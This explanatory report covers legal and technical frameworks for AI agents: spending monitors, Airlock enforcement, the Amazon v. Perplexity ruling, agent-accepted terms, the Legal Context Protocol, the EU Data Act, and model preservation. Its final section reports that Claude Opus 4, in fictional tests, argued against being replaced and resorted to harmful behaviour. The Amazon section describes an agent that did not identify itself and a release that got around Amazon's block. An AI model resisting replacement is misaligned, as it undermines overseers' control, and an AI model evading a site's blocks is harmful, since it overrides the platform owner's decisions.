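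For the sample's spending cap, this advantage is small, because the host's running total takes less work than a Lean proof for each payment. Proofs are more useful when no simple rule separates safe calls from unsafe ones, or when several conditions interact. Neither method stops an agent from making a poor choice among permitted options. Shi and colleagues say that Progent's scope excludes attacks that trick an agent into favouring one seller's product.

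### Agent Contracts: budgets and end conditions

Some expensive failures involve no attacker. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) starts from a report of two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The framework, published in January, specifies an agent's inputs, outputs, permitted tools, budgets, time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. A monitor outside the agent tracks its resource use and halts the agent when it exceeds a limit. Every contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. An agent that delegates work can't hand out more than its own budget.

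The monitor can let an agent exceed its token limit, because a model provider reports the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) only after a call has finished. If an agent has used 49,000 of its 50,000 tokens and the next call takes 5,000, it ends up at 54,000, and the monitor can block only the call after that. An Airlock would instead require proof of a paid query's maximum cost before the query started. Simple counts don't have this problem, so Agent Contracts could enforce the sample's limit of 5,000 requests exactly.

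Ye and Tan ran four experiments with two small Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite.

| Task | With a contract | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing code, 70 problems | 3,461 tokens on average; 52.9% solved | 34,606 tokens on average; 60.0% solved |
| Research by three agents, 50 topics | No budget over-allocated; one agent halted after an overrun | One run failed badly |
| Crisis messages, 24 scenarios | 23% fewer tokens; similar quality | One agent never submitted an answer |
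| Logic puzzles, 50 problems | 70%, 76% or 86% solved, depending on the reasoning allowed | Not tested |

The token budget probably explains little of the 90% saving in the coding experiment, since the average run used only 3,461 of the 50,000 tokens allowed. The saving seems more likely to have come from limiting the agents under contract to three attempts instead of six and repeatedly reminding them of the limits in their prompts. The contract may also have led the agents to solve fewer problems. They solved 37 of the 70 problems with it and 42 without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real loss.

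In the research experiment, Ye and Tan report that the budgets assigned to agents in advance never added up to more than the total. However, one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it, an overrun of 40%. The monitor is still good protection against runaway bills, because a 40% overrun is much better than eleven days in a loop. It would not be good enough for a clause that the agent must never break, such as the one on the family's passport.

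### Who runs the Airlock

According to Ciliberto and colleagues, anyone may host an Airlock, because both parties use remote attestation to check which software is running before they sign. Who owns the machine probably still matters, given the 2025 attacks on attested hardware. A host that ran the Airlock for its own agreement with the firm would have a motive to tamper with it. Using a third party that both sides trust, an option the paper also mentions, would largely remove that motive, but a company holding many customers' escrow money and payment credentials would attract thieves. An Airlock also can't issue refunds at the deadline if its machine has no power.

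The Airlock restrains the agent inside it, so it does little for the four sample clauses that bind the host, but it could help with the uptime credit. The host could deposit 5 euros, and the Airlock would release the money to the firm on proof from a monitoring company's records that uptime had fallen below 99.5%. The firm would no longer depend on the host's billing department. The paper suggests remedies of this kind but leaves their design to future work.

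Both parties can read the Airlock's log, which contains its readings and every accepted request with its proof. An auditor could therefore recheck the proofs without trusting the agent that wrote them. Rechecking wouldn't show whether the readings were true, so the auditor would still need something like the provider's own statement of charges.

The framework could let people and small organisations hire agents that they can't inspect. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the cost of writing contracts and finding proofs, and on the terms that Airlock providers offer. Lean's existing automation can handle routine arithmetic, such as checking the spending cap. Each proof is valid for only a limited number of the Airlock's control steps, so harder proofs may expire before they are found. A firm that pays 50 euros a month for hosting can't afford a specialist to formalise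 its agreement. It would need a template, and whoever wrote it would have much the same influence as whoever compiles the list of agreements in MyTerms.

Reliable enforcement can also harm people outside the agreement. Secret price-fixing often breaks down because one company cheats. If two hosts bound their pricing agents never to undercut each other, neither could cheat, and their customers would pay more. A threat also becomes more credible if the party making it can't back down. The paper suggests that some contracts could require extra approval or disclosure before an Airlock accepts them. Someone would then have to read the terms, which the parties may have good reasons to keep confidential.

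## A platform's terms in court: the Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling on AI agents

Few agents work behind a checkpoint as strict as the Airlock, so a platform's owner may have to ask a court to keep an unwanted agent out. Amazon did so in November 2025, when it sued the AI search company Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled against Amazon under the hacking law but left it free to enforce its terms of service.

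### An agent in the shopper's browser

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains how it works. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Every request to Amazon comes from the browser on the user's computer. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

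Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity declined to identify the Assistant through a user-agent string, the line of text that tells a website which program is connecting. Identifying it would have let Amazon block it. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

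Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, and California's equivalent. The Ninth Circuit's decision in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) seemed to favour Amazon. Power Ventures ran a website that reached Facebook through its users' accounts, and the court held it liable for continuing after Facebook had told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes how Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that case in March 2026. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August.

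### Who did the accessing

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. The judges held that "whoever" means a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They then considered whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. They concluded that the user had, because the user's browser had communicated with Amazon, with Perplexity's software as an aid to navigation.

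Perplexity had compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address automatically. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for navigating the store, so the Assistant's acts were Perplexity's. This argument has some force, because the agent could have done the same shopping if Perplexity had run the browser on its servers, and the result might then have been different.

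The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss the CFAA requires, or whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. They also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself be accessing a website.

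Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" and ignored an earlier Ninth Circuit ruling (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The ruling depends heavily on what those servers did, so the accusation could matter a good deal if Amazon proves it.

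### What withdrawing permission now achieves

After Power Ventures, a platform could send a developer a letter withdrawing permission and treat any later visit as unauthorised access. That letter now has little effect under the CFAA if the agent works like Comet's, because the developer isn't the one visiting. The platform would have to withdraw permission from the user, who is usually also its customer. The court didn't decide whether a user violates the CFAA by continuing to send an agent after such a notice. Techdirt wrote in the headline of *Ninth Circuit* (2026) that a user's agent can't violate the CFAA but the user might.

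The position is less clear for an agent that runs in the cloud. Suppose the bookkeeping agent logs in to the firm's bank from the hosting company's machines, and the bank objects. The bank could argue that the hosting company accessed its systems, or that the firm did so through rented equipment. It seems more natural to say the firm did if the hosting company supplies only the machine. The argument that the hosting company did is stronger if it also supplies the model and the harness, since its software then chooses each step. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at what providers do for their users, with an "undefined and currently invisible line" beyond which the provider becomes responsible.

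### Contract, hacking law and blocking

Amazon's loss under the CFAA doesn't oblige it to admit AI agents. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant that shops for users, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already written that Muse couldn't see users' passwords (Constantin).

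The notice combines two of the three routes open to a platform. They have different requirements and differ greatly in how useful they are to a small firm with a complaint against its host.

| Route | Is an agreement needed? | What the claimant has to show | Use to a small operator against a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Yes | A binding term, a breach and usually a loss | A claim for a credit or refund, up to the liability cap |
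| Unauthorised access | No | A person accessed a computer without permission, with a loss of at least $5,000 | Very little if the host owns the machines |
| Blocking | No | Nothing | None, though it can leave or stop paying |

LinkedIn, a social network for professionals, eventually succeeded with a contract claim. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, was not accessing them "without authorization" under the CFAA. The trial court later found that hiQ had nevertheless broken LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case, which began in 2017, ended in December 2022 when the companies agreed to a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban.

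Amazon will find it harder to enforce its terms against Perplexity if Perplexity never accepted them. Amazon's customers did accept them, so its clearest claim may be against those customers, whom it least wants to sue. The court confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through terms of service "for its users". Other claims, such as trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's property), don't depend on a contract, but the court didn't rule on those.

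The CFAA, the federal hacking law, offers the bookkeeping firm almost no protection against its own host. If a technician at the hosting company reads the client ledger out of curiosity, the technician is probably authorised to use that computer. The Supreme Court held in Van Buren v. United States (2021) that people don't exceed their authorised access by looking at permitted files for an improper reason. The memory privacy clause is therefore useful because it can make the reading a breach of contract even if it isn't a crime under the CFAA.

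The firm could probably afford to bring a contract claim only in a small-claims court or a cheap arbitration, because a lawyer's first letter might easily cost more than the 600 euros the firm could recover under the liability cap. Blocking the agent is much cheaper if the host can recognise it.

### Accepting new terms at two in the morning

A contract claim requires that somebody agreed to the terms. Suppose the host replaces its terms at 2:00 a.m. Exporting the agent's memory, which used to be free, now costs 500 euros, and disputes must go to arbitration in another country. At 2:10, a firm's bookkeeping agent logs in to pay a bill, reaches a page with the new terms, clicks "accept" and pays. The owner is asleep and learns of the change four months later, when the firm wants to leave.

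If American law applies, the starting point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted in some form. It defines an electronic agent as a program used independently to start an action or respond, without review by a person. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or read the resulting terms. The firm therefore can't avoid the contract just by showing that no human saw the page. But section 14 leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law, so the firm can still argue that the page didn't give fair notice, for example because the fee was behind three links.

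Section 10 of the same act lets people undo some mistakes. If the owner had personally ordered 100 gigabytes of storage instead of 10 from the host's automated shop, and had no chance to correct the order, the owner could cancel it. The owner would have to notify the host promptly, follow any reasonable instructions for returning what was delivered and not have benefited from it. The rule protects a human who makes an error in dealing with a machine, so it doesn't help the firm in the overnight example, where the agent clicked. The ordinary law on mistakes applies instead.

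Courts have rarely applied that law where both sides were programs. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Quoine v. B2C2, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. A fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had led a trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer had known and rejected the defence of mistake, because the programmer had not been trying to exploit an error. This test suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody programmed its decision to accept the host's terms.

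In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which is binding only where a legislature enacts it. The Model Law attributes an automated system's act by whatever procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the act to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party can't rely on an act if that party knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it.

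The firm might not benefit from that rule, because an owner who lets an agent log in every night can reasonably expect it to come across an update page. But the firm would have a better case if the host had deliberately shown the new fee only to agents, while their owners were asleep.

The reference to an agreed procedure suggests adding a simple clause to the sample agreement, under which changes would bind the firm only if the owner signs them with a key the agent doesn't have. The agent could then keep paying bills under the old terms while the owner reads the new ones. A host like AWS, which refuses terms added by customers, would have to offer the clause itself.

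A host can also be held responsible for what its own agent says. *Law at the Speed of AI* mentions a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If the host's sales agent had promised a free export, the host might find it just as hard to disown the promise.

### A standard place for the terms

Each of these arguments requires evidence of which terms the agent saw. On 24 June 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers private dispute resolution, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol to provide that evidence. In *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the AAA notes that when people trade, they leave behind drafts, messages and signed copies. Agents that make millions of transactions a day may leave a partial record or none, and the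 two sides' records may conflict.

Under the protocol, each service puts a small JSON file at a fixed address on its website. According to the research firm Four Pillars, the protocol has four tiers, and all but the first are optional.

| Tier | What it adds | In the overnight example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The address of the terms | The agent can find the new terms |
| 2 | A hash of their text | The host can't quietly alter them afterwards |
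| 3 | Signed consent | The record shows that the agent's key accepted this version |
| 4 | Links to dispute resolution and similar services | The firm can see who decides about the 500-euro fee |

The hash can also accompany the payment, which ties the payment to one version of the terms. VDAC uses hashes and signatures similarly but also logs each request. The Legal Context Protocol is simpler to adopt because a host can begin by publishing a file that points to its existing terms.

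A better record may not help the weaker side. In the overnight example, it would prove that the agent accepted the fee, which is the host's case. The AAA acknowledges in *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that the protocol doesn't address model mistakes or settle questions about an agent's authority. The firm would still need other evidence to argue those points.

The Legal Context Protocol doesn't prescribe one way to enforce the terms. Its *Level 4* page, which predates the launch, lists arbitration, mediation, escrow and a go-between that checks delivery before or around the time of payment. It suggests such checks for large numbers of small transactions, where a later dispute would cost more than it could recover.

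*Agent Legal Context*, another pre-launch draft, sets out a process for resolving disputes. Software may apply prewritten rules to decide disputes below a threshold that the vendor sets. The vendor must disclose this and state the threshold, which is $1,000 in the draft's example. A human mediator or arbitrator must be available for larger disputes, and for smaller ones if the automated process fails. A dispute ends as enforced, withdrawn or rejected.

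At $1,000, every money claim the bookkeeping firm is likely to have would go to the software first, including a claim for the full 600 euros under the liability cap. If the host's rule is that the latest accepted version governs, the software compares the hashes and rejects the firm's objection to the export fee. That rejection may not count as a failure of the process, so the firm might never reach a human who could consider whether the agent should have been able to accept the fee.

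A coalition of companies joined the launch, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026). Their participation shows some commercial interest, but it doesn't show that agents are using the protocol or that anyone has resolved a dispute through it.

### Contracts that both sides' software runs

The Legal Context Protocol can carry terms that one side wrote alone. *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, instead proposes that two organisations sign "relationship contracts" before their agents deal with each other. A head agreement sets the general terms between the organisations, further contracts cover particular business functions, and an agent with unusual powers needs its own contract. The paper calls its whole design the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA).

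Each agent has a checkpoint called a legal interlock, which checks its actions against the contract and can allow or deny them, escalate the question to a person, or forward it to a system that has more information. Both sides' interlocks receive the same version of the shared clauses. If the firm and its host used AULA, a new page on the host's website at 2:00 wouldn't change the version that the firm's interlock applies, because the two organisations would have to amend the contract to do that.

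The paper also offers a useful way to handle vague words, which is to keep a clause in ordinary language and attach a precise rule that covers only part of its meaning. In the paper's example, an agent must act "as a good agent" and also call home five times every 24 hours for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy. Software can check the calls and stop the agent from buying tickets without an answer, while a person or court can decide later whether it acted as a good agent. By default, the ordinary language prevails in a legal dispute.

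The same method could improve the sample's data use clause. The parties would keep the promise to use client data only for bookkeeping, and add a rule that the agent may send it only to the tax office, the bank and the firm's accountant. The interlock could enforce the list. The agent would escalate the question of whether it may use the data to prepare a loan application. A court could still find a breach if someone on the list misused the data.

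For use in later disputes, the interlock records the clause and version it applied, its decision, the time and a hash of what the agent sent or received. This record is better evidence than ACAP's self-written reasons because a separate program produces it, although somebody still has to run that program honestly. The parties can choose how much of their dealings the system can access.

AULA remains a proposal, and the paper lists testing as an open question. It cites tests in which a similar layer of rules improved all four models used to advise the public sector, across about 12,600 scored responses. Those models answered questions, whereas AULA has to govern payments and data transfers between organisations. AULA also requires a national registry that links every agent to a legal person, and the paper doesn't address how two agents could form a contract on their own. This omission may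 not matter much to large companies that already negotiate contracts with each other, but the bookkeeping firm would probably still receive its relationship contract as a finished document.

### Who chooses the arbitrator

Both designs allow arbitration, in which a private decision-maker issues a ruling, called an award, that courts will usually enforce. Speed is a strong argument for it. LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ took about five years, while a hosting dispute over a few hundred euros could often be decided from the contract, the logs and a page of explanation from each side. Arbitration also helps when the parties are in different countries. According to the Legal Context Protocol's website, awards under the AAA's commercial rules are enforceable in more than 170 countries through the New York Convention, an arbitration treaty. A judgment from a small-claims court in Lyon might be much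 harder to enforce in California.

Software may also reduce the cost. The AAA has developed an AI arbitrator with the consulting firm McKinsey that breaks claims into arguments and drafts an award. A human arbitrator validates every output. This review is a sensible safeguard, but it limits how cheap a case can become. Even a fee that is low by legal standards can exceed the 5 euros the host owes for an outage.

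The main objection is that the host writes the clause, so it can choose the institution, the place, the language and the threshold below which software decides. The host may also appear before the same institution hundreds of times, while the firm will probably do so once. An institution that depends on hosts to name it in their contracts has a reason to keep them satisfied, even if its arbitrators are honest. The AAA is in a similar position because it helps maintain the protocol, which can direct disputes to its own service.

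Arbitration clauses can also require each customer to bring a claim alone. If an outage entitles 10,000 customers to 5 euros each, the host owes 50,000 euros, but almost nobody will start a case over 5 euros. A group claim in court could make the host pay. When the proceedings are private, customers may also never learn that someone else has already won.

A fairer clause could let the customer choose between two institutions or go to a local small-claims court, require the host to pay any fee above a small amount, and let either side ask for a human decision whatever the sum. Such a clause is not difficult to write, but the host has little reason to offer it to a customer who can't negotiate.

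Even a fair arbitrator may be too slow if the host holds something the firm needs. A firm that needs its ledger for a tax return due in two weeks will probably pay the host's 500-euro fee to get it. The firm would then have to decide whether recovering the money was worth a case abroad, unless a statute such as the EU Data Act had stopped the host from charging the fee.

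## The EU Data Act: terms a host may not impose

The host could charge a firm in California the 500-euro export fee, but probably not a firm in Lyon. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers cloud hosts anywhere that serve customers in the EU. Article 13 cancels certain unfair terms between businesses, and Articles 23 to 31 give customers a right to leave with their data.

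### When a host has imposed a term

Under Article 13, an unfair term that one business imposes on another isn't binding on the second. A host has imposed a term if it supplied the wording and the customer tried to negotiate but couldn't influence it. According to the recitals, the introductory notes to the law, a term isn't imposed if the customer simply accepted it. If the host and customer disagree about whether a term was imposed, the host has to prove that it wasn't.

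This test works poorly for standard terms. A firm that clicks "accept" because it knows the host won't negotiate may get less protection than one that first emails a request for changes it expects the host to refuse. An agent could easily send such a request before every acceptance and keep the refusal as evidence, though a court might not regard an automatic message as a real attempt to negotiate.

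Article 13 covers terms on access to and use of data, and on liability and remedies when a party breaches or ends a data-related obligation. It doesn't cover the main subject of the contract or whether the price is fair. The sample's spending cap, request limit and uptime promise therefore probably fall outside it. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the host's term does | Status | Example |
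|---|---|---|
| Limits the host's liability for intentional acts or gross negligence | Always unfair | The 600-euro cap applies even if the host sells the client ledger |
| Excludes remedies for non-performance, or liability for a breach | Always unfair | The firm has no claim if the host loses the agent's memory |
| Lets only the host interpret the contract or decide whether data meets it | Always unfair | The host alone decides what "bookkeeping" means |
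| Limits remedies inappropriately, or extends the customer's liability | Presumed unfair | The firm pays for leaks the host caused |
| Lets the host use data in a way that seriously harms the customer's interests | Presumed unfair | The host offers its own bookkeeping service to the firm's clients |
| Keeps the customer from using its own data adequately | Presumed unfair | The firm may read its ledger but not analyse it |
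| Keeps the customer from leaving within a reasonable period | Presumed unfair | The firm has to give two years' notice |
| Denies the customer a copy of its data, during the contract or for a reasonable time afterwards | Presumed unfair | The host locks the memory on the last day |
| Lets the host end the contract at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds | Presumed unfair | The host closes the account overnight in tax season |
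| Lets the host substantially change the price or the data it shares, with no valid reason and no right to leave | Presumed unfair | The host halves the data in each export |

The Data Act treats terms on its "black" list as always unfair and terms on its "grey" list as presumed unfair. A host can defend a grey-listed term by showing that it is fair in the particular case. Mondaq's *Data Act deep dive* says the lists are modelled on consumer law and are a first for European legislation on contracts between businesses.

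The lists could affect some current terms. For example, AWS gives customers no retrieval period if it ends their contracts because it has lost a technology supplier. If a European firm had tried to negotiate that exception, a court might well presume it unfair. But the law is meant only for excessive terms, and according to the recitals, most terms favouring one side remain valid. If a court strikes out a term, the rest of the contract normally continues.

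Article 13 applies to contracts signed after 12 September 2025. From 12 September 2027 it will also apply to older contracts with no end date and to some very long-term ones.

### Leaving a host, day by day

The switching rules apply whether or not the customer tried to bargain. They cover services that give customers on-demand access to shared computing resources, including rented servers, development platforms and much online software. Most agent hosting should qualify, but an online shop that an agent visits probably doesn't. The rules exempt test versions that a host offers for a limited time. Anthropic launched Managed Agents as a public beta, and customers and hosts may disagree about whether a paid beta is a test version. Before customers sign, the host has to tell them which rules don't apply.

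Suppose the firm tells its host on 1 March 2027 that it is moving. If the contract sets the longest notice and transition periods normally allowed, and the shortest retrieval period, the move looks like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The firm gives notice |
| 1 May | The two-month notice period ends and the transition starts |
| 31 May | The 30-day transition ends |
| 30 June | The 30-day period for retrieving data ends |
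| From 1 July | The host has to erase the firm's data |

During the transition, the host has to keep the service running, give reasonable help and keep the data secure. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the host must explain why within 14 working days of the request and propose a longer period of up to seven months, which here could run to 1 December. The firm can also extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate.

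The sample's deletion clause can require the host to delete the memory before the retrieval period ends. If the move succeeds early, on 10 May, the contract ends that day and the host must delete the memory by 9 June. But the retrieval period starts only after the agreed transition, so the firm can still ask for its data until 30 June. The parties should count the 30 days from the end of the transition. The duty to erase applies only if the switch succeeded, and the firm would still find it hard to prove that no copy survives.

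From 12 January 2027, hosts may not charge for switching. Until then, they may charge no more than their direct costs. The host therefore couldn't demand 500 euros for the export in this example. It can still charge the normal 50 euros a month until the contract ends, and the recitals allow a "proportionate" penalty for leaving a fixed-term contract early. If the firm leaves a one-year contract with six months to go, the host might claim much of the remaining 300 euros, but the law doesn't specify how much would be proportionate.

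### When the host ends the contract

The calendar starts only when the customer decides to leave, but the sample's exit clause also covers termination by the host, for which the Data Act sets no fixed notice period. If the host announces on 1 March that it will close the account on 15 March, the firm has to argue under Article 13 that 14 days is unreasonably short, given the time it needs to find a comparable host and the money it would lose. It can argue this only if the host imposed the term, and the host can answer that it had serious grounds, such as a security risk.

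The firm could respond on 2 March by asking to switch. The switching rules require the host to continue the service during the transition, but they don't specify whether a request postpones a termination that the host has already announced. An agreement could settle this with one line stating that no termination takes effect before the firm has its export.

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 is more precise. It protects businesses that sell to consumers through online marketplaces, app stores and similar services. A platform that wants to end such a business's account must normally give 30 days' notice and state its reasons, citing the specific facts and the contract term it relies on. There are exceptions, such as for businesses that have repeatedly broken the platform's terms.

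Under that rule, if the platform decided on 1 March to close an account, the account would stay open until 31 March. The rule also addresses the complaint about vague suspension notices, but it wouldn't help the bookkeeping firm against its host, because the host doesn't connect the firm with consumers.

### What the agent can take with it

Customers have a right to their "exportable data", meaning their input and output data and the metadata their use generated. They can also move "digital assets", such as applications and settings that they have a right to use independently of the hosting contract. Hosts may hold back their own trade secrets and other protected material.

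The agent's memory is very probably exportable, since it consists of the firm's documents and notes the agent made while working for the firm. Logs of the agent's actions should also be exportable. The host's log of its staff's access is less clearly exportable, because the recitals exclude security data whose export would expose the host to attack.

Settings include access rights and the instructions the firm wrote for the agent. The firm can take these with it, but not a harness or model that belongs to the host.

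Having the files doesn't guarantee that the agent will work elsewhere. A company that rents out bare servers must take reasonable measures to help the customer achieve comparable functioning with the new host. Other hosts must provide open interfaces free of charge and, where no common European standard exists, export the data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. Some agents search their memory using lists of numbers calculated by a particular model. Another model can't use those lists, so the firm would have to recalculate them from the original notes.

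In a related objection, the German business school Frankfurt School (2026) argues in a policy paper that incompatible software architectures, interfaces and data formats hinder migration more than differences in what the services can do. It also doubts that the law needs separate switching rules.

### A contract program that someone can stop

Article 36 regulates smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. A smart contract is any program, with or without a blockchain, that executes an agreement automatically and protects the integrity and order of the records it uses. Businesses that sell such programs, or deploy them for others, must ensure that the programs resist errors and manipulation, control access, follow the agreement's terms and can be stopped safely. These businesses must also keep an archive after shutdown, and assess and declare that the program meets all these requirements.

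A connector that automatically releases data under a signed agreement could fall under Article 36. An Airlock that releases the agent's memory to a new host might be covered, but one that only controls payments probably wouldn't be, because nobody is sharing data under the contract.

The requirement for a safe stop conflicts somewhat with the purpose of automatic enforcement. If the host alone could stop the program, it could escape any term it disliked. The recitals address this by treating termination as implying the consent of both parties. But if a faulty program starts sending the client ledger to the wrong company, the firm can't wait for the host's consent. A sensible contract could let either side pause the transfers but require both to agree before ending the program permanently.

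### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025, the Commission published a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks its changes in the text of the Data Act. The legislative tracker BILL lists changes to articles before and after Article 13, but none to Article 13.

The switching rules would loosen for some hosts. According to Taylor Wessing, a law firm, custom-made services under contracts from before 12 September 2025 would be exempt, except for basic infrastructure such as rented servers. Small and medium-sized hosts would get a similar exemption. The ban on switching charges would still apply in both cases. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states. That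 text would expressly permit early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts.

Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the package would remove the Data Act's requirements for smart contracts. Frankfurt School welcomes this because it considers Article 36, which sets those requirements, impracticable. The parties would then have to decide who can stop a smart contract.

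The Commission also proposed to repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation. The title of the Council of the EU's June *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) still included the repeal. But the title of a revised draft, Table.Media's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, lists the regulation among both the laws to amend and the laws to repeal, so the Council's position is unclear. A draft opinion from a committee of the European Parliament (2026) argues for keeping safeguards against unfair suspension.

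None of this is law yet, so the Platform-to-Business Regulation and all the Data Act articles described here remain in force. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations with Parliament would follow. *Digital Omnibus*, a December article from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament has paused its own negotiations because of a split in its largest group.

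### Are minimum terms worth the cost?

The case for such rules is strongest for customers that can't bargain, like the bookkeeping firm. Unlike MyTerms, which depends on many people making the same demand, the Data Act gives the firm its exit rights even if no other customer asks for them. Most of these rights are also simple enough for a program to check before the firm signs:

```
customer's exit          obligation, binds host
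   notice period      <= 2 months
   transition         <= 30 days
   data retrieval     >= 30 days
   switching charge    = 0 EUR from 12 January 2027
```

The program would still need a person to judge exceptions such as technical unfeasibility. Hosts don't have to publish their terms in machine-readable form, because the law requires exported data to be machine-readable but requires the contract only to be in writing. The European Commission's digital package includes optional standard clauses for cloud contracts, which could be a good basis for a shared template.

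Supramundane Agency's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026) argues that clear rules and predictable enforcement help competition, because large incumbents can absorb uncertainty as a cost of doing business. This is a better argument for fixed numbers, such as the 30 days, than for words such as "unreasonably". The European Law Institute's *Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* calls for simpler switching rules and more certainty about customers' rights and charges.

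Small companies bear some of the costs too. A host with five employees has to build export tools, document its data formats and help departing customers, and it may pass the expense on to those who stay. Taylor Wessing notes that older custom-made contracts could need expensive renegotiation to comply. But the committee of the European Parliament warns that broad exemptions would weaken customers' right to move their data. Small firms often rent from small hosts, so exempting a small host can make it harder for its small customers to leave. Limiting the exemption to older contracts seems a reasonable compromise, since new customers would keep their rights.

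The Data Act does little about AI agents in particular. It has no rules on how much an agent may spend, how many requests it may send or whether it can accept new terms when its owner is unavailable. Article 13 could cancel a term that let the host exploit the client ledger, but it wouldn't stop a curious technician from reading the ledger. The Act has detailed rules for only two of the sample's seven clauses, deletion and exit.

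Enforcement is mostly national. The firm can complain to the authority in its own country, but the authority where the host is established, or has its legal representative, normally handles the case. Each member state sets its own penalties. Data protection authorities can impose fines on the scale of those under the EU's privacy law for breaches of some other chapters of the Data Act, but not for breaches of its rules on unfair terms or switching. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a plan by two parliamentary committees to add oversight provisions.

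The Commission doesn't have to evaluate the enforcement system until 12 September 2028, so it is too early to judge how well authorities will handle complaints. For a firm that urgently needs its ledger, a quick decision may matter more than the size of a fine. The recitals encourage authorities to use interim measures "where appropriate", but the articles set no deadline for acting on a complaint.

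## Promises made to the AI itself: model preservation and proposed deals

The Data Act protects the firm that pays for an agent, not the agent itself. Some people want AI systems to benefit too, because the systems may have interests that matter morally or because an AI that expects something in return may be safer to work with. An AI can't be a party to a hosting agreement, since the legal party is normally its operator, so a promise to the AI has to take another form.

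### What Anthropic keeps

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and Anthropic could use them to run a retired model again.

Anthropic will also interview each model before retiring it and record what the model says about its development and use, along with any preferences it has about future models. Anthropic does not commit to acting on those preferences. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was fairly neutral about its own retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview protocol and published a support page.

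Part of the motive is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and, when it had no other options, resorted to harmful behaviour. Anthropic also mentions users who miss old models and researchers who want to study them. The reason it calls most speculative is that retirement might harm the models themselves.

In the format of the sample agreement, the promise might look like this:

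```
model preservation     obligation, binds Anthropic
   keep the weights of every released model
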